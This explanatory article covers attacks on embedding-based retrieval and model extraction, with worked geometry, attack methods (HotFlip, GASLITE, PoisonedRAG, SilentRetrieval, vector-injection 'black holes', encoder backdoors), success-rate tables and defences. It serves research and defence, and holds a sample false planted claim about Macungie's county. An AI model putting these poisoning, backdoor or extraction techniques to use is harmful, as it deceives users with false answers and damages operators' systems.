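# Embedding manipulation and model extraction: how the attacks work, how they are tested and how providers defend against them

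## What embeddings are and what an attacker can see or change

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Search engines, recommendation services and chatbots that look things up in documents rely on embeddings because a computer can compare lists of numbers far more quickly than it can compare texts. An attacker can change what a search finds by planting text in the collection being searched. An attacker who obtains stored embeddings can try to reconstruct the private texts they represent, which researchers call embedding inversion. In model extraction, an attacker queries a model through its public interface and uses the answers to work out some of its internal numbers or to train a copy.

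Most of these attacks can be carried out without breaking in, because they use parts of the system that a useful service has to expose, such as a collection that accepts new documents or an interface that answers questions. What an attack can achieve therefore depends heavily on which parts of the system the attacker can see or change.

### From text to vector

An encoder, the model that produces an embedding, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a vector for each token, and pools these vectors into one. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ways of pooling. Encoders built on BERT, an older language model, take the vector of a special marker token or average the vectors of all the tokens. Encoders built on recent large language models typically take the last token's vector, because each token's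 vector in those models depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last one reflects the whole text.

In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) write the encoder as a function φ: Vⁿ → ℝᵈ. It takes a sequence of n tokens from the vocabulary V and returns d numbers, however long the text is. The value of d varies by product. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) list 768 for the open encoder GTR-base, 1,024 for Mistral's mistral-embed and 1,536 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Several of the encoders that Li and colleagues tested produce 4,096. Developers usually train an encoder by contrastive learning. They give it pairs of related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and adjust the weights until the vectors of each pair are closer to each other than to the vectors of unrelated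 texts.

The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), where ‖a‖ = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + a_d²)

The sum in the numerator is the dot product, and the division removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The result ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction).

In a two-dimensional example, a query has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), document A has (1, 0) and document B has (0, 1). All three vectors have length 1, so dividing by their lengths doesn't change the scores. Document A scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8 and document B scores 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the search returns A first.

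Now add a document C at (0, 2). It points the same way as B, so its cosine similarity to the query is also 0.6. But its dot product with the query is 1.2, so a system that ranks by dot product would put C at the top. Encoders differ in which measure they use. Contriever, an older encoder tested by Li and colleagues, uses the dot product. They link its vulnerability to crafted passages to this measure, because an attacker can raise a passage's rank just by making its vector longer.

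### From vector to answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds this kind of search to a language model so that the model can answer from documents it never saw in training. Before any user asks a question, the operator first cuts the documents into chunks, often of a few hundred words. One reason is that encoders limit how much text they accept, from 512 to 128,000 tokens among the models that Li and colleagues compared. Another is that a single vector for a long report averages over everything in it, so a question about one paragraph may match it poorly.

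The encoder then turns each chunk into a vector, and the operator stores the vectors in a vector database, which is built to find the entries nearest to a given vector. Many operators rent this database from another company. Morris and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the owner of the documents keeps the text and sends the host only the embeddings, on the assumption that they reveal little about the text.

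When a question arrives, the same encoder turns it into a vector, and the database returns the k chunks with the highest scores. Exact search compares the question's vector with every stored vector. Large services often use approximate nearest-neighbour search instead, which skips most of the comparisons but sometimes misses a good match. Many pipelines then add a reranker, a slower model that scores the question and one candidate chunk together. A reranker could well put document B above document A in the example, because it works from the words themselves rather than from two separately computed vectors.

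In the final step, the software copies the text of the best few chunks, without their vectors, into the language model's prompt next to the question, and the model generates an answer. To change that answer, a planted passage must have a vector close enough to the question's vector to be retrieved, and its wording must then influence the model's output.

### What a model's interface gives out

Outsiders reach most commercial models through an API (application programming interface), which takes a request from a program and sends back a response. The provider decides what the response can include besides the model's output. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main API, lists several extras that users can request. One is the text of passages retrieved from the customer's files, each with a relevance score between 0 and 1. Another is log probabilities, both for the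 tokens the model chose and for the most likely alternatives.

Log probabilities matter for extraction because of where they come from. A language model gives every possible next token i a raw score zᵢ, its logit, and converts the scores to probabilities by

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Taking logarithms gives log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ. Anyone who sees the log probabilities of two tokens therefore knows the difference between their logits, up to rounding, whereas the text alone shows only which token the model picked. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) list five kinds of output from classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories: the top label alone, the label with its score, the top k scores, all the scores, and the raw logits. They expect attacks to grow more effective with each step down this list.

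Providers have been moving down this ladder, though the evidence on current models is patchy. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that models in the GPT-5 series return the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer did get log probabilities from GPT-5.1 after setting its reasoning effort to "none". These are users' reports, not statements of policy. If the same rule holds for newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra provides no log probabilities at all, because it rejects requests with reasoning switched off, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models.

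Reasoning models also generate intermediate text before the final answer, known as a reasoning trace or chain of thought, which would be valuable training material for a competitor. According to the same guide, the API does not return the raw trace. It reports how many reasoning tokens the model used, and it can give the developer an encrypted version of the trace to send back with the next request. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that users of the earlier models o3 and o4-mini see only a summary of the reasoning, and gives safety as the reason. When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, it also cited competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison took that to mean that OpenAI did not want others to train on its models' reasoning, and objected that developers cannot see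 how a model handled their prompt. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* confirms that the full trace is, however, available to anyone who runs the open-weight gpt-oss models, which the company gives away.

Finally, some APIs are built to return embeddings. A customer sends a text and receives its vector, so anyone with an account can collect as many pairs of text and vector as they are willing to pay for.

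### Who can do what

The attacks differ in the access they need and in the attacker's goal. The table shows both, but it is a simplification because real attackers often combine several kinds of access.

| What the attacker can do | How that comes about | What it is good for | What else usually helps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write to the corpus | The system indexes web pages, wikis, reviews or uploaded files | Distorting retrieval, and through it the answer | A guess at users' questions; knowledge of the encoder |
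| Read stored vectors | A leaked database, or a dishonest host | Inferring the text behind the vectors | Queries to the same encoder |
| Query the model | An ordinary API account | Recovering parameters; copying behaviour | Money for many queries; a model of one's own to train |
| Read the weights | An open-weight release, or theft | Computing precisely how a change of wording moves a vector | A way to get documents into the corpus |

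Security researchers call the last kind of access white-box and the query-only kind black-box. White-box access is realistic because many retrieval systems use encoders that anyone can download.

For attacks on stored vectors, Elaasar and Lopes assume a passive attacker who holds some embeddings, knows which encoder produced them and can send that encoder any text they choose, but can't see its weights or the original texts. These assumptions are modest for a commercial encoder. For attacks on language models, *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes black-box access and a limited query budget. The survey uses "extraction" broadly, to include recovering training data and hidden prompts as well as the model's behaviour or parameters.

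Jagielski and colleagues point out that queries alone cannot recover the exact weights of many networks, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, a neuron might multiply its input by 2, set negative values to zero, and multiply the result by 3. Changing the 2 to 4 and the 3 to 1.5 leaves the output the same for every input. The most an attacker can get from queries is therefore a functionally equivalent model, one that agrees with the original on all inputs. An attacker who wants to copy behaviour doesn't need full equivalence, and trains a second model on the first one's answers (distillation) until the two agree often enough to be useful.

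### How researchers score an attack

The usual measure for attacks on retrieval is the attack success rate in the top k results, or ASR@k, which is the share of test queries that return at least one planted document among the first k results. Li and colleagues use k = 20 and test on questions that the attack did not use to build its documents, so the score reflects whether the attack generalises. When the attacker had full access to the weights of the encoder Contriever, ten planted documents among about 2.7 million passages reached an ASR@20 of 78.8% on Natural Questions, a standard set of search questions. When the researchers built documents against one encoder and tested them on another, the rate stayed below 1% for every pair, even with fifty documents. An ASR@k therefore means little unless the attacker's level of access is reported with it. The result also depends on k, since a planted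 document in 19th place counts as a success at k = 20 but would never reach the language model in a system that passes on only five chunks.

Reconstructed text needs different measures. Suppose the original is "the patient saw Dr Ames on Monday about a cough" and the attacker recovers "the patient saw Dr Amis on Monday about a cough".

- Exact match asks whether the two texts are identical. Here they are not, so the score is 0.
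- Token F1 measures overlap in vocabulary. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of recovered tokens that are right) and recall (the share of original tokens recovered). Counting words as tokens, both are 9/10, so F1 is 0.9. Word order plays no part: the same ten words in scrambled order would also score 0.9.
- BLEU, a measure from machine translation, does reward order. It takes the share of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words in the reconstruction that also occur in the original, and combines them in a geometric mean, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. The shares here are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7, and the score is (3/16)^¼ ≈ 0.66, or 66 on the usual scale of 100.

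These numbers can differ widely. In one run by Morris and colleagues on 32-token passages, token F1 was 97 out of 100, but only 40.6% of the passages matched exactly. Definitions of exact match also vary, since Morris and colleagues require a perfect match while Elaasar and Lopes ignore capital letters and surrounding spaces. BLEU can also change considerably between runs of what should be the same attack. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a replication of the work by Morris and colleagues, reports a BLEU of 14.7 on Natural Questions passages, compared with 32.7 in the original.

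None of these scores shows whether the sensitive part leaked. In the example, the only error is in the doctor's name, so an attacker who wanted to know about the cough still gets all of that information. Researchers who want to measure leaks of names or diagnoses have to count them separately.

For copied models the important distinction is between accuracy, how often the copy is right, and fidelity, how often it agrees with the original. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) defines fidelity as the share of test inputs on which the two models give the same top label, and counts an attack as successful if it reaches a chosen fidelity within a fixed number of queries. Five emails and a flawed spam filter show how the two measures come apart:

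| Email | Truth | Original filter | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | spam | spam | spam | spam |
| 2 | spam | fine | fine | spam |
| 3 | fine | fine | fine | fine |
| 4 | fine | fine | fine | fine |
| 5 | fine | spam | spam | fine |

Copy 1 repeats both of the original's mistakes, so its fidelity is 5/5 and its accuracy is 3/5. Copy 2 classifies every email correctly, so its accuracy is 5/5, but it agrees with the original on only three emails, so its fidelity is 3/5. Someone who wants a free spam filter would prefer copy 2, while a spammer would prefer copy 1 because a message that gets past it will probably get past the original too.

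Fidelity also depends on which inputs the researcher tries. Jagielski and colleagues trained image classifiers repeatedly on the same labels with different random seeds and measured how often the classifiers agreed. Agreement was 93.4% on ordinary test images, 67.1% on images altered to cause errors and 60.2% on random noise. So a copy with 93% fidelity on ordinary inputs may be about as close as training on a model's answers can get, and may still behave differently on unusual inputs. Two answers from language models can mean the same thing even if every sentence differs, so a fidelity figure for a copied chatbot also depends on what the researcher counted as the same answer.

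## Altering what a retrieval system finds

Attackers can usually distort retrieval most easily through the text of documents, because many systems index pages that outsiders can write. Corpus poisoning means adding documents to a searchable collection so that the search returns them for chosen queries. An attacker with more access can corrupt the encoder during its training, so that certain words produce a misleading vector, or write false vectors directly into the database. Much of the work on planted text starts from a short geometric argument.

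### The best vector for a planted passage

Suppose an attacker has m sample queries with vectors q₁, …, q_m and wants to write one passage whose vector p is close to all of them. If every vector has length 1, cosine similarity is the same as the dot product, and the mean similarity is

(p·q₁ + … + p·q_m) / m = p·q̄, where q̄ = (q₁ + … + q_m) / m

So the attacker can average the queries first and compare p with the average, q̄. A dot product equals the two vectors' lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. Since p has length 1, p·q̄ is largest when p points the same way as q̄. The best choice is therefore p = q̄/‖q̄‖, the mean query scaled to length 1, and its score is ‖q̄‖, the length of the mean query before scaling.

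For the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1), the mean is (0.5, 0.5), which has length √0.5 ≈ 0.707. The best passage is at (0.707, 0.707) and scores 0.707 on each query. The queries (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) are closer together, and their mean, (0.7, 0.7), has length 0.99. The best passage is still at (0.707, 0.707), but it now scores 0.99 on both queries, so a genuine document would have to match a query almost perfectly to outrank it.

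This is why a narrow topic is easier to target than all queries at once. The square of ‖q̄‖ is the average similarity over all pairs of queries, including each query's similarity of 1 with itself. The best possible score is about 0.9 for 100 queries with a similarity of 0.8 to one another, and 0.1 for 100 completely unrelated queries.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) derive this objective in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* and point out that it requires no knowledge of the documents already in the collection. But the mean is only a proxy for the attacker's goal, which is to appear in the top results for as many queries as possible. In the first example, suppose each query has a genuine document that scores 0.75 and the search returns one result. The passage at (0.707, 0.707) would never appear. A passage at (1, 0) has a lower mean score, 0.5, but would come first for one of the two queries.

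An attacker who can plant several passages avoids this problem by grouping the queries and aiming one passage at each group. In the example, two passages give each query its own perfect match. Finding the best grouping is computationally intractable in general, so Ben-Tov and Sharif use k-means, a standard method for grouping nearby vectors.

### From the vector to a text

The attacker still has to find a text whose embedding lies near the ideal point. No simple formula runs an encoder backwards, and nobody can try every text, because a passage of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 has 30,000¹⁰⁰ possible versions. The attacker also can't move a text gradually towards the target, because text can only change by whole tokens.

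HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018 as an attack on text classifiers, gets round this with gradients. An encoder first converts each token into an input vector. The gradient g at one position shows how the passage's score would respond to a small change in that input vector. Replacing a token that has input vector a with one that has input vector b should then change the score by roughly

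(b − a)·g

If the gradient g is (0.3, −0.1) and the current token is at (1, 1), a replacement at (2, 1) should raise the score by 0.3, and one at (1, 3) should lower it by 0.2. One gradient calculation gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one, so the attacker runs the encoder on the most promising candidates and keeps the best. Repeating this many times moves the passage's vector towards q̄.

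Zhong and colleagues applied the method to retrieval in 2023, and much of the later work builds on theirs. When Ben-Tov and Sharif retested that attack on single queries, it sometimes did worse than pasting the query into the passage. On the encoder Contriever, for example, the attack's passage reached the top ten for 49% of queries, compared with 96% for pasting. They attribute this mainly to how the passage is tokenized. The attack chooses a sequence of tokens, but the collection stores text, which the encoder may split into different tokens.

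Their own attack, GASLITE, discards any candidate that this round trip changes. It also replaces several tokens in each round and averages the gradient over slightly altered versions of the text to make the estimates more reliable. Removing any one of these changes cut its success by 5 to 16%.

Computing gradients requires the encoder's weights, but an attacker can also search with queries alone. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), a software framework for this kind of text search, adapts a random search that other researchers built to make chatbots break their own rules. The program changes part of the text at random, requests the new embedding, and keeps the change if the similarity to the mean query rises. An API that returns embeddings suits this search because the attacker can calculate each attempt's exact score. If the encoder belongs to an outside company, the requests go to that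 company, and the operator of the search service under attack never sees them.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also compared 14 search methods on four encoders under equal computing budgets. The top three were GCG, a descendant of HotFlip originally used against chatbots, and two GCG variants. GASLITE ranked lower, although its authors had found it stronger than GCG in 2024. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran every method with the settings they had chosen for attacks on chatbots, which may have put GASLITE at a disadvantage. The experiment also supports using mean similarity as the objective. Ranking the methods by the similarity they achieved gave almost the same order as ranking them by how often the retrieval system returned the planted passage, with a rank correlation of about 0.95.

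### What a few passages achieve

In 2024 Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine encoders on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with real search queries. They began each planted passage with a fixed statement that the attacker wanted to spread, and optimised only the text after it. The results closely followed the embedding geometry.

| Target | Planted passages | Queries with a planted passage in the top ten |
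| --- | --- | --- |
| One known query | 1 | 100% on all nine encoders |
| Unseen queries on a known topic | 10 | More than 50% on average for six of the nine encoders |
| Unseen queries on any subject | 100 | 5–20% for most encoders |

The fixed statement alone never reached the top ten in the single-query test. A single optimised passage had no success with most encoders when the queries could be on any subject.

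Either the search for words or the geometry of the embeddings could limit these rates. To find out which, Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated an attack that put the ideal vectors directly into the index, as if someone had found a perfect text for each. On topic queries, GASLITE's real passages achieved most of the ideal vectors' success. With ten passages, a better search could therefore add only a little, and an attacker who wanted to cover more queries would have to plant more passages.

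Two case studies come closer to real use. In the first, the researchers invented a phone brand and tried to promote it in the MS MARCO collection, to which they had added 200 passages promoting rival brands. Ten copies of a plain advertisement never reached the top ten for questions about buying a phone, but ten optimised versions did so for 76% of the questions held back for testing. The invented brand appeared alongside the established ones without pushing them out. Apple's share fell only from 77.5% to 75%, since a planted passage takes up just one of the ten places.

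In the second case, the researchers loaded the seven Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI, a chat application that answers from a user's documents, and inserted ten passages they had already built from MS MARCO queries about Harry Potter. The software cut the books into chunks in its own way and often merged a planted passage with genuine text. A planted passage still appeared among the three chunks sent to the language model for 65% of the 20 test questions, compared with 5% for the bare statement.

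The 2026 *TROPT* experiments extended the topic attack to a commercial encoder. Ben-Tov and Sharif again planted ten passages in the MS MARCO collection, using 61 queries about Harry Potter to build them and another 62 to test them. They attacked the open encoder E5 with gradients and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small through its API alone. Planted passages reached the top ten for 72% to 76% of the test queries. That gap is only two or three queries, too few to show a meaningful difference between the two attacks. The results show that hiding an encoder's weights does not prevent the attack. Because the experiment covered only one topic and one commercial encoder, it does not show how common the vulnerability is among commercial products.

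### Which encoders resist

The full results from Li and colleagues show that Contriever is an extreme case of weakness to planted documents. They had full access to the weights of the eight encoders they attacked, and planted fifty documents of 50 tokens each in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages, targeting the whole range of queries in each dataset. The table gives the percentage of unseen queries that returned at least one planted document in the top 20.

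| Encoder | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| Linq | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |
| DIVER | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Contriever and BGE-M3 use the older BERT-style design, and the other six encoders are built on large language models. The newer encoders mostly resist the attack better, but results vary greatly by dataset. Linq appears safe on MS MARCO but does poorly on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from two documents. Larger models also seem more resistant. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% for the smallest model to 11% for the largest.

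The low numbers may understate the encoders' vulnerability, because Li and colleagues attacked only with a version of HotFlip. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's broad-query test, the HotFlip attack of Zhong and colleagues stayed below 6%, while GASLITE did markedly better on the same encoders. Ben-Tov and Sharif also ran GASLITE on the smallest Qwen3 encoder. When targeting a single known query, it always reached the top ten. On topic queries, the encoder was about as vulnerable as the nine others were on average. Both are easier targets than a broad mix of queries, but the results mean that Qwen3's row doesn't establish general resistance.

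GTE's zeros are harder to interpret. The encoder may be hard to fool, or the token search may have failed to make progress on it. Putting the ideal vectors into GTE's index, as Ben-Tov and Sharif did with their encoders, would help to distinguish the two. If the vectors reached the top results, GTE would have the weakness and only the token search would have failed. Li and colleagues suspected that GTE's attention mechanism, which lets each token draw on the text before and after it, might explain its stability. They converted a small Qwen3 encoder to the same design and found no consistent gain. But the conversion may have needed far more training than they gave it, and GTE's developers have not published enough about how they trained it to settle the matter.

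The failure of planted documents to transfer between encoders protects an operator mainly when outsiders can't find out which encoder the system uses. An attacker who can query the target encoder, as in the *TROPT* experiment, doesn't need transfer. Li and colleagues also warn that an attacker could do much better by first training an imitation of the target encoder and attacking that, though they did not test this.

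Planted passages carry over between sets of questions when the encoder stays the same. Passages built from a broad sample of MS MARCO queries worked more often on financial and scientific questions than on MS MARCO's own test queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif, who built the passages, suggest that a varied sample produces passages that work well on a narrower set of questions.

### Hubs and the shape of the vector space

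In a space with hundreds of dimensions, some vectors are among the nearest neighbours of an unusually large number of others. Researchers call these vectors hubs and the tendency hubness. Hubs occur naturally, but an attacker can try to create one by writing a passage whose embedding is close to the mean query embedding.

*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) shows that a deliberate hub can far exceed a natural one. In a system that finds images from captions, a single altered image, built using 100 random captions, came first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions. The strongest natural hub came first for 102. Text is harder to manipulate because an attacker can change an image's pixels by tiny amounts but has to replace whole words. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, a single text passage aimed at queries on all subjects mostly failed, so the image result is a poor guide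 to document search.

If deliberate hubs drive these attacks, some encoders may be easier to attack because of how their vectors are arranged. The best-supported factor is the similarity measure. Ranking by dot product favours long vectors and sets no upper limit on p·q̄. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that dot-product encoders were generally more vulnerable, and that success rose with the length of the planted vectors. When they penalised long vectors in the search and discarded any passage whose vector was longer than the longest genuine one, success against one Contriever variant fell to 9.6%. The attack did not produce such long vectors on one dot-product encoder, a version of MPNet, and Ben-Tov and Sharif could not explain why.

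Anisotropy is the main candidate explanation for why some encoders that use cosine similarity are easier to attack than others. In an anisotropic encoder, the vectors crowd into one part of the space, so even unrelated texts look similar. Ben-Tov and Sharif found E5 consistently easier to attack than MiniLM. Arbitrary toxic statements had an average similarity of 0.685 to unrelated queries in E5, compared with 0.016 in MiniLM.

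It isn't obvious that crowding should help an attacker, since it raises the scores of genuine documents as well. An idealised calculation shows why it might. Suppose every vector combines a direction u that all texts share with a part specific to the text, and suppose two unrelated texts have similarity c. A planted passage that points exactly along u scores √c with every query. A genuine passage scores c + (1 − c)s, where s is the similarity of its specific part to that of the query. The genuine passage comes out ahead only if

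s > √c / (1 + √c)

The genuine passage needs an s of more than 0.17 when c = 0.04 and more than 0.44 when c = 0.64, so crowding makes a hub harder to outrank. But the threshold never exceeds 0.5, so an encoder that places good answers very close to their questions could resist hubs even in a crowded space. Average similarity alone therefore isn't enough to determine how vulnerable an encoder is.

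Li and colleagues compared the average similarity of each encoder's document vectors with the encoder's vulnerability to poisoning, leaving out Contriever. The correlation was 0.91 on MS MARCO, but they report no comparable link on the other two datasets. The MS MARCO result rests on only seven encoders, four of which had attack rates below 1%. A second measure of crowding, how evenly the vectors use the available dimensions, showed no reliable relationship with vulnerability on any dataset. Neither did the spectral norm, a measure of how strongly a network's layers can amplify small changes.

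Li and colleagues then trained a small Qwen3 encoder to spread its vectors out. This cut the average similarity on a set of financial questions from 0.801 to 0.139 without any loss of search quality, but the encoder did not become consistently more stable when they misspelled or reworded queries. They do not report testing the retrained encoder against poisoning, which would show whether crowding causes the vulnerability. For now, vector length explains much of Contriever's weakness, and crowding is a plausible partial explanation for the rest.

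### Writing vectors straight into the database

An attacker who can write to the vector database doesn't need to find words for the ideal point. The attacker can store the vector itself and attach any text to it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, studied this attack and called it the Black-Hole Attack, because vectors near the centre of a collection attract queries from all around. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who tested encoders for planted text.)

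In high dimensions, a vector at the centre of a randomly scattered collection is nearer to a typical document than any other document is, unless the collection is so large that a few documents happen to land close together. Let v be the average squared distance from a document to the centre. The average squared distance between two independent documents is 2v, because their difference has twice the variance, and in high dimensions most distances lie close to these averages. In simulations by Li, Zhou and colleagues, a central vector was almost never the nearest neighbour in 10 dimensions, but in 1,000 dimensions it could be the nearest neighbour of every document.

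Real collections contain many topics, so one centre isn't enough. When the researchers put all their vectors at the centre of the whole collection, the vectors took about 30% of the top-ten places. Dividing the collection into more than 3,000 clusters and placing vectors at the centre of each worked better. With exact search and three encoders, at least one malicious vector reached the top ten for 90–94% of queries on HotpotQA, 70–80% on Natural Questions and 46–72% on MS MARCO. Approximate search gave similar results.

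The amount of tampering matters when comparing these figures with those for planted text. Li, Zhou and colleagues inserted vectors equal to 1% of the collection, or about 88,000 entries on MS MARCO, while Ben-Tov and Sharif planted ten passages. Inserting vectors works against queries on any subject, but it needs privileged access and leaves far more evidence.

The attacker doesn't have to read the database first. In another version of the attack, the researchers collected queries from public datasets, encoded them with the target's encoder, clustered the vectors and used the cluster centres. On six of 14 datasets, this beat the version with full access to the stored documents. Questions tend to be phrased differently from documents, and their vectors often lie in a somewhat different region, so a vector at the centre of a query cluster is likely to be closer to a new query. This version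 has the same mean-query objective as before but doesn't require a search for words. The attack was weak on four datasets where the query and document vectors largely overlapped.

Attackers could realistically poison a public dataset that comes with ready-made embeddings, which developers download to save the cost of computing their own. Li, Zhou and colleagues poisoned copies of three such datasets, and malicious vectors appeared in the top ten results for 94–99% of test queries.

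Defences against hubs have had mixed results. One approach shifts and rescales all vectors to remove the centre's advantage. The best-balanced variant cut the malicious share of top-ten places to between 2% and 12%, but it reduced recall, the share of correct results found, to 59–77%. Another approach runs trial searches and removes the vectors that come up suspiciously often. With stored documents as the trial queries, this reduced the malicious share on HotpotQA from 77% to 7% when the attacker had built the vectors from the database. When the attacker had used public queries, the share fell only from 93% to 92%, because the trial searches came from the wrong region of the space. Trial searches that resemble users' real questions would be the natural remedy.

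*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes a more elaborate scanner, which also checks whether a suspected hub attracts queries from many unrelated clusters and whether its rank is stable. In its developers' own evaluation, it caught 90% of planted hubs while flagging 0.2% of the collection. Both rates can only hold for small attacks. In a database of a million vectors, flagging 0.2% produces 2,000 alerts, but catching 90% of the 10,000 malicious vectors in an attack at the 1% level would require at least 9,000.

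Recomputing every embedding from its text removes all forged vectors, but Li, Zhou and colleagues consider this too resource-intensive to do often. A spot check of a downloaded dataset takes much less computation. If 1% of the vectors don't match their texts, a random sample of 500 has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, chance of including at least one mismatch. The check requires the texts and the encoder used to build the dataset, and it becomes less reliable as the share of forged vectors falls.

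### Backdoors in the encoder

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the model that produces the vectors. According to Li, Zhou and colleagues' summary of earlier work, the attacker alters the training data so that the encoder places any text containing a certain trigger, such as a rare word, near a point the attacker has chosen. Adding the trigger to a malicious document then makes it look similar to harmless documents on another subject, and the search may return it in place of relevant ones.

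If the trigger moves a text's embedding to the mean query embedding for a topic, it replaces the whole token search. But the attacker needs much deeper access, either to tamper with the encoder's training data or to supply a modified encoder that someone else downloads. An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the backdoor, because test texts are unlikely to contain the trigger. Recomputing the embeddings would not help, because the corrupted encoder would produce the same false vectors.

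## When planted passages change the answer, and how systems resist them

A planted passage can rank first in a search and still not change the answer. Chunking may split the planted text, and a reranker may drop it before the language model receives it. If it arrives whole, it often appears alongside genuine passages that contradict it, and the model may have learned the right answer in training.

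Zou, Geng and colleagues, who first published the PoisonedRAG attack in 2024, set two conditions for a planted text to succeed. The search must return the text (the retrieval condition), and the model must then give the attacker's answer (the generation condition). A string of optimised nonsense can meet the first condition but fail the second.

### From five planted texts to one

PoisonedRAG attacks one known question at a time. The attacker picks the question and a false answer, then prepares several short passages that state the false answer as fact. To get the passages retrieved, an attacker who can't see the encoder's weights adds the question to each one. An attacker who has the weights can refine the wording with HotFlip.

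*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reproduces five of these texts for a question about which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. The right answer is Lehigh County, but all five texts say Montgomery County. Two of them also call Lehigh a common mistake, which gives the model a reason to reject the right answer if another passage contains it.

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) cites a 97% attack success rate for PoisonedRAG with five planted texts per question. The rate is the share of targeted questions that the system answers with the attacker's false answer. To succeed, an attack normally has to get its texts retrieved and have them lead the model to that answer.

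The experimental set-up helps to explain such a high figure. Five planted texts can fill a prompt that holds five passages, leaving no genuine evidence. Zou and colleagues also counted a success whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the output, even in a denial such as "Macungie is not in Montgomery County". Jiao and colleagues gave models ten passages, five of them from PoisonedRAG. Llama-2-13B, an older open model, gave the false answer to 77–87% of questions, depending on the dataset, while GPT-4o did so for 23–40%.

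Some later attacks plant only one text per question. This leaves less evidence, but the text has to compete with genuine passages. Qian rebuilt four earlier attacks under this limit and compared them with a new one, SilentRetrieval. The attacker had the weights of the encoder, Contriever. The test used 3,452 questions from Natural Questions and a collection of 361,000 passages. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the answers, and GPT-4 judged whether each one endorsed the false claim. The last column of the table gives the planted text's perplexity, a measure of how unusual its wording is. Genuine passages had an average perplexity of 28.

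| Attack | Planted text in the top ten (%) | False answer endorsed (%) | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhong and colleagues | 72.3 | 38.4 | 847 |
| PoisonedRAG | 78.6 | 48.2 | 413 |
| GASLITE | 76.8 | 44.1 | 39 |
| Joint-GCG | 81.2 | 62.8 | 156 |
| SilentRetrieval | 84.6 | 57.5 | 32 |

PoisonedRAG succeeded half as often in Qian's test as in the original. Planting one text instead of five probably explains part of the drop, but Qian also judged success more strictly and used different false answers, so the comparison can't show how much each change mattered. Joint-GCG, which optimises one text against both the encoder and the language model, changed the most answers, but its wording is noticeably odd.

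### A fluent lie

SilentRetrieval starts from the genuine passage that the search ranks first for the question. A language model adds a sentence that states the false answer in the passage's own style. The extra sentence moves the passage's vector, which often lowers its rank sharply. When Qian made no other change, the passage stayed in the top ten for only 38.2% of questions. The attack therefore rewords the passage before adding the sentence, so that the passage's vector stays close to the question's.

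The rewording must also look natural, which the attack measures by perplexity. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ)),

where p(wᵢ) is the probability that a language model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/30, the perplexity would be 30. SilentRetrieval penalises any wording that scores above 50, a limit that about 95% of the genuine passages meet.

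The 57.5% success rate probably overstates the effect of the planted false sentence. In a control experiment, Qian planted the reworded passage without that sentence, and GPT-4 still counted 21.3% of the answers as endorsing the false claim. Some of the counted successes must therefore have other causes, such as the model's own errors or lenient judging.

The attack also has practical limits. About a third of the successful attacks failed when Qian rephrased the question. The attack also often failed on well-established facts such as the speed of light, where the model gave the answer it had learned in training. In a collection of 21 million passages, the success rate fell to 41.5%. An attacker can compensate by planting more passages. Planting three per question raised the rate from 57.5% to 69.2% in the original collection. Qian tested four language models, all small or old by current standards,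 and GPT-4o's resistance to PoisonedRAG suggests that newer models might resist this attack better.

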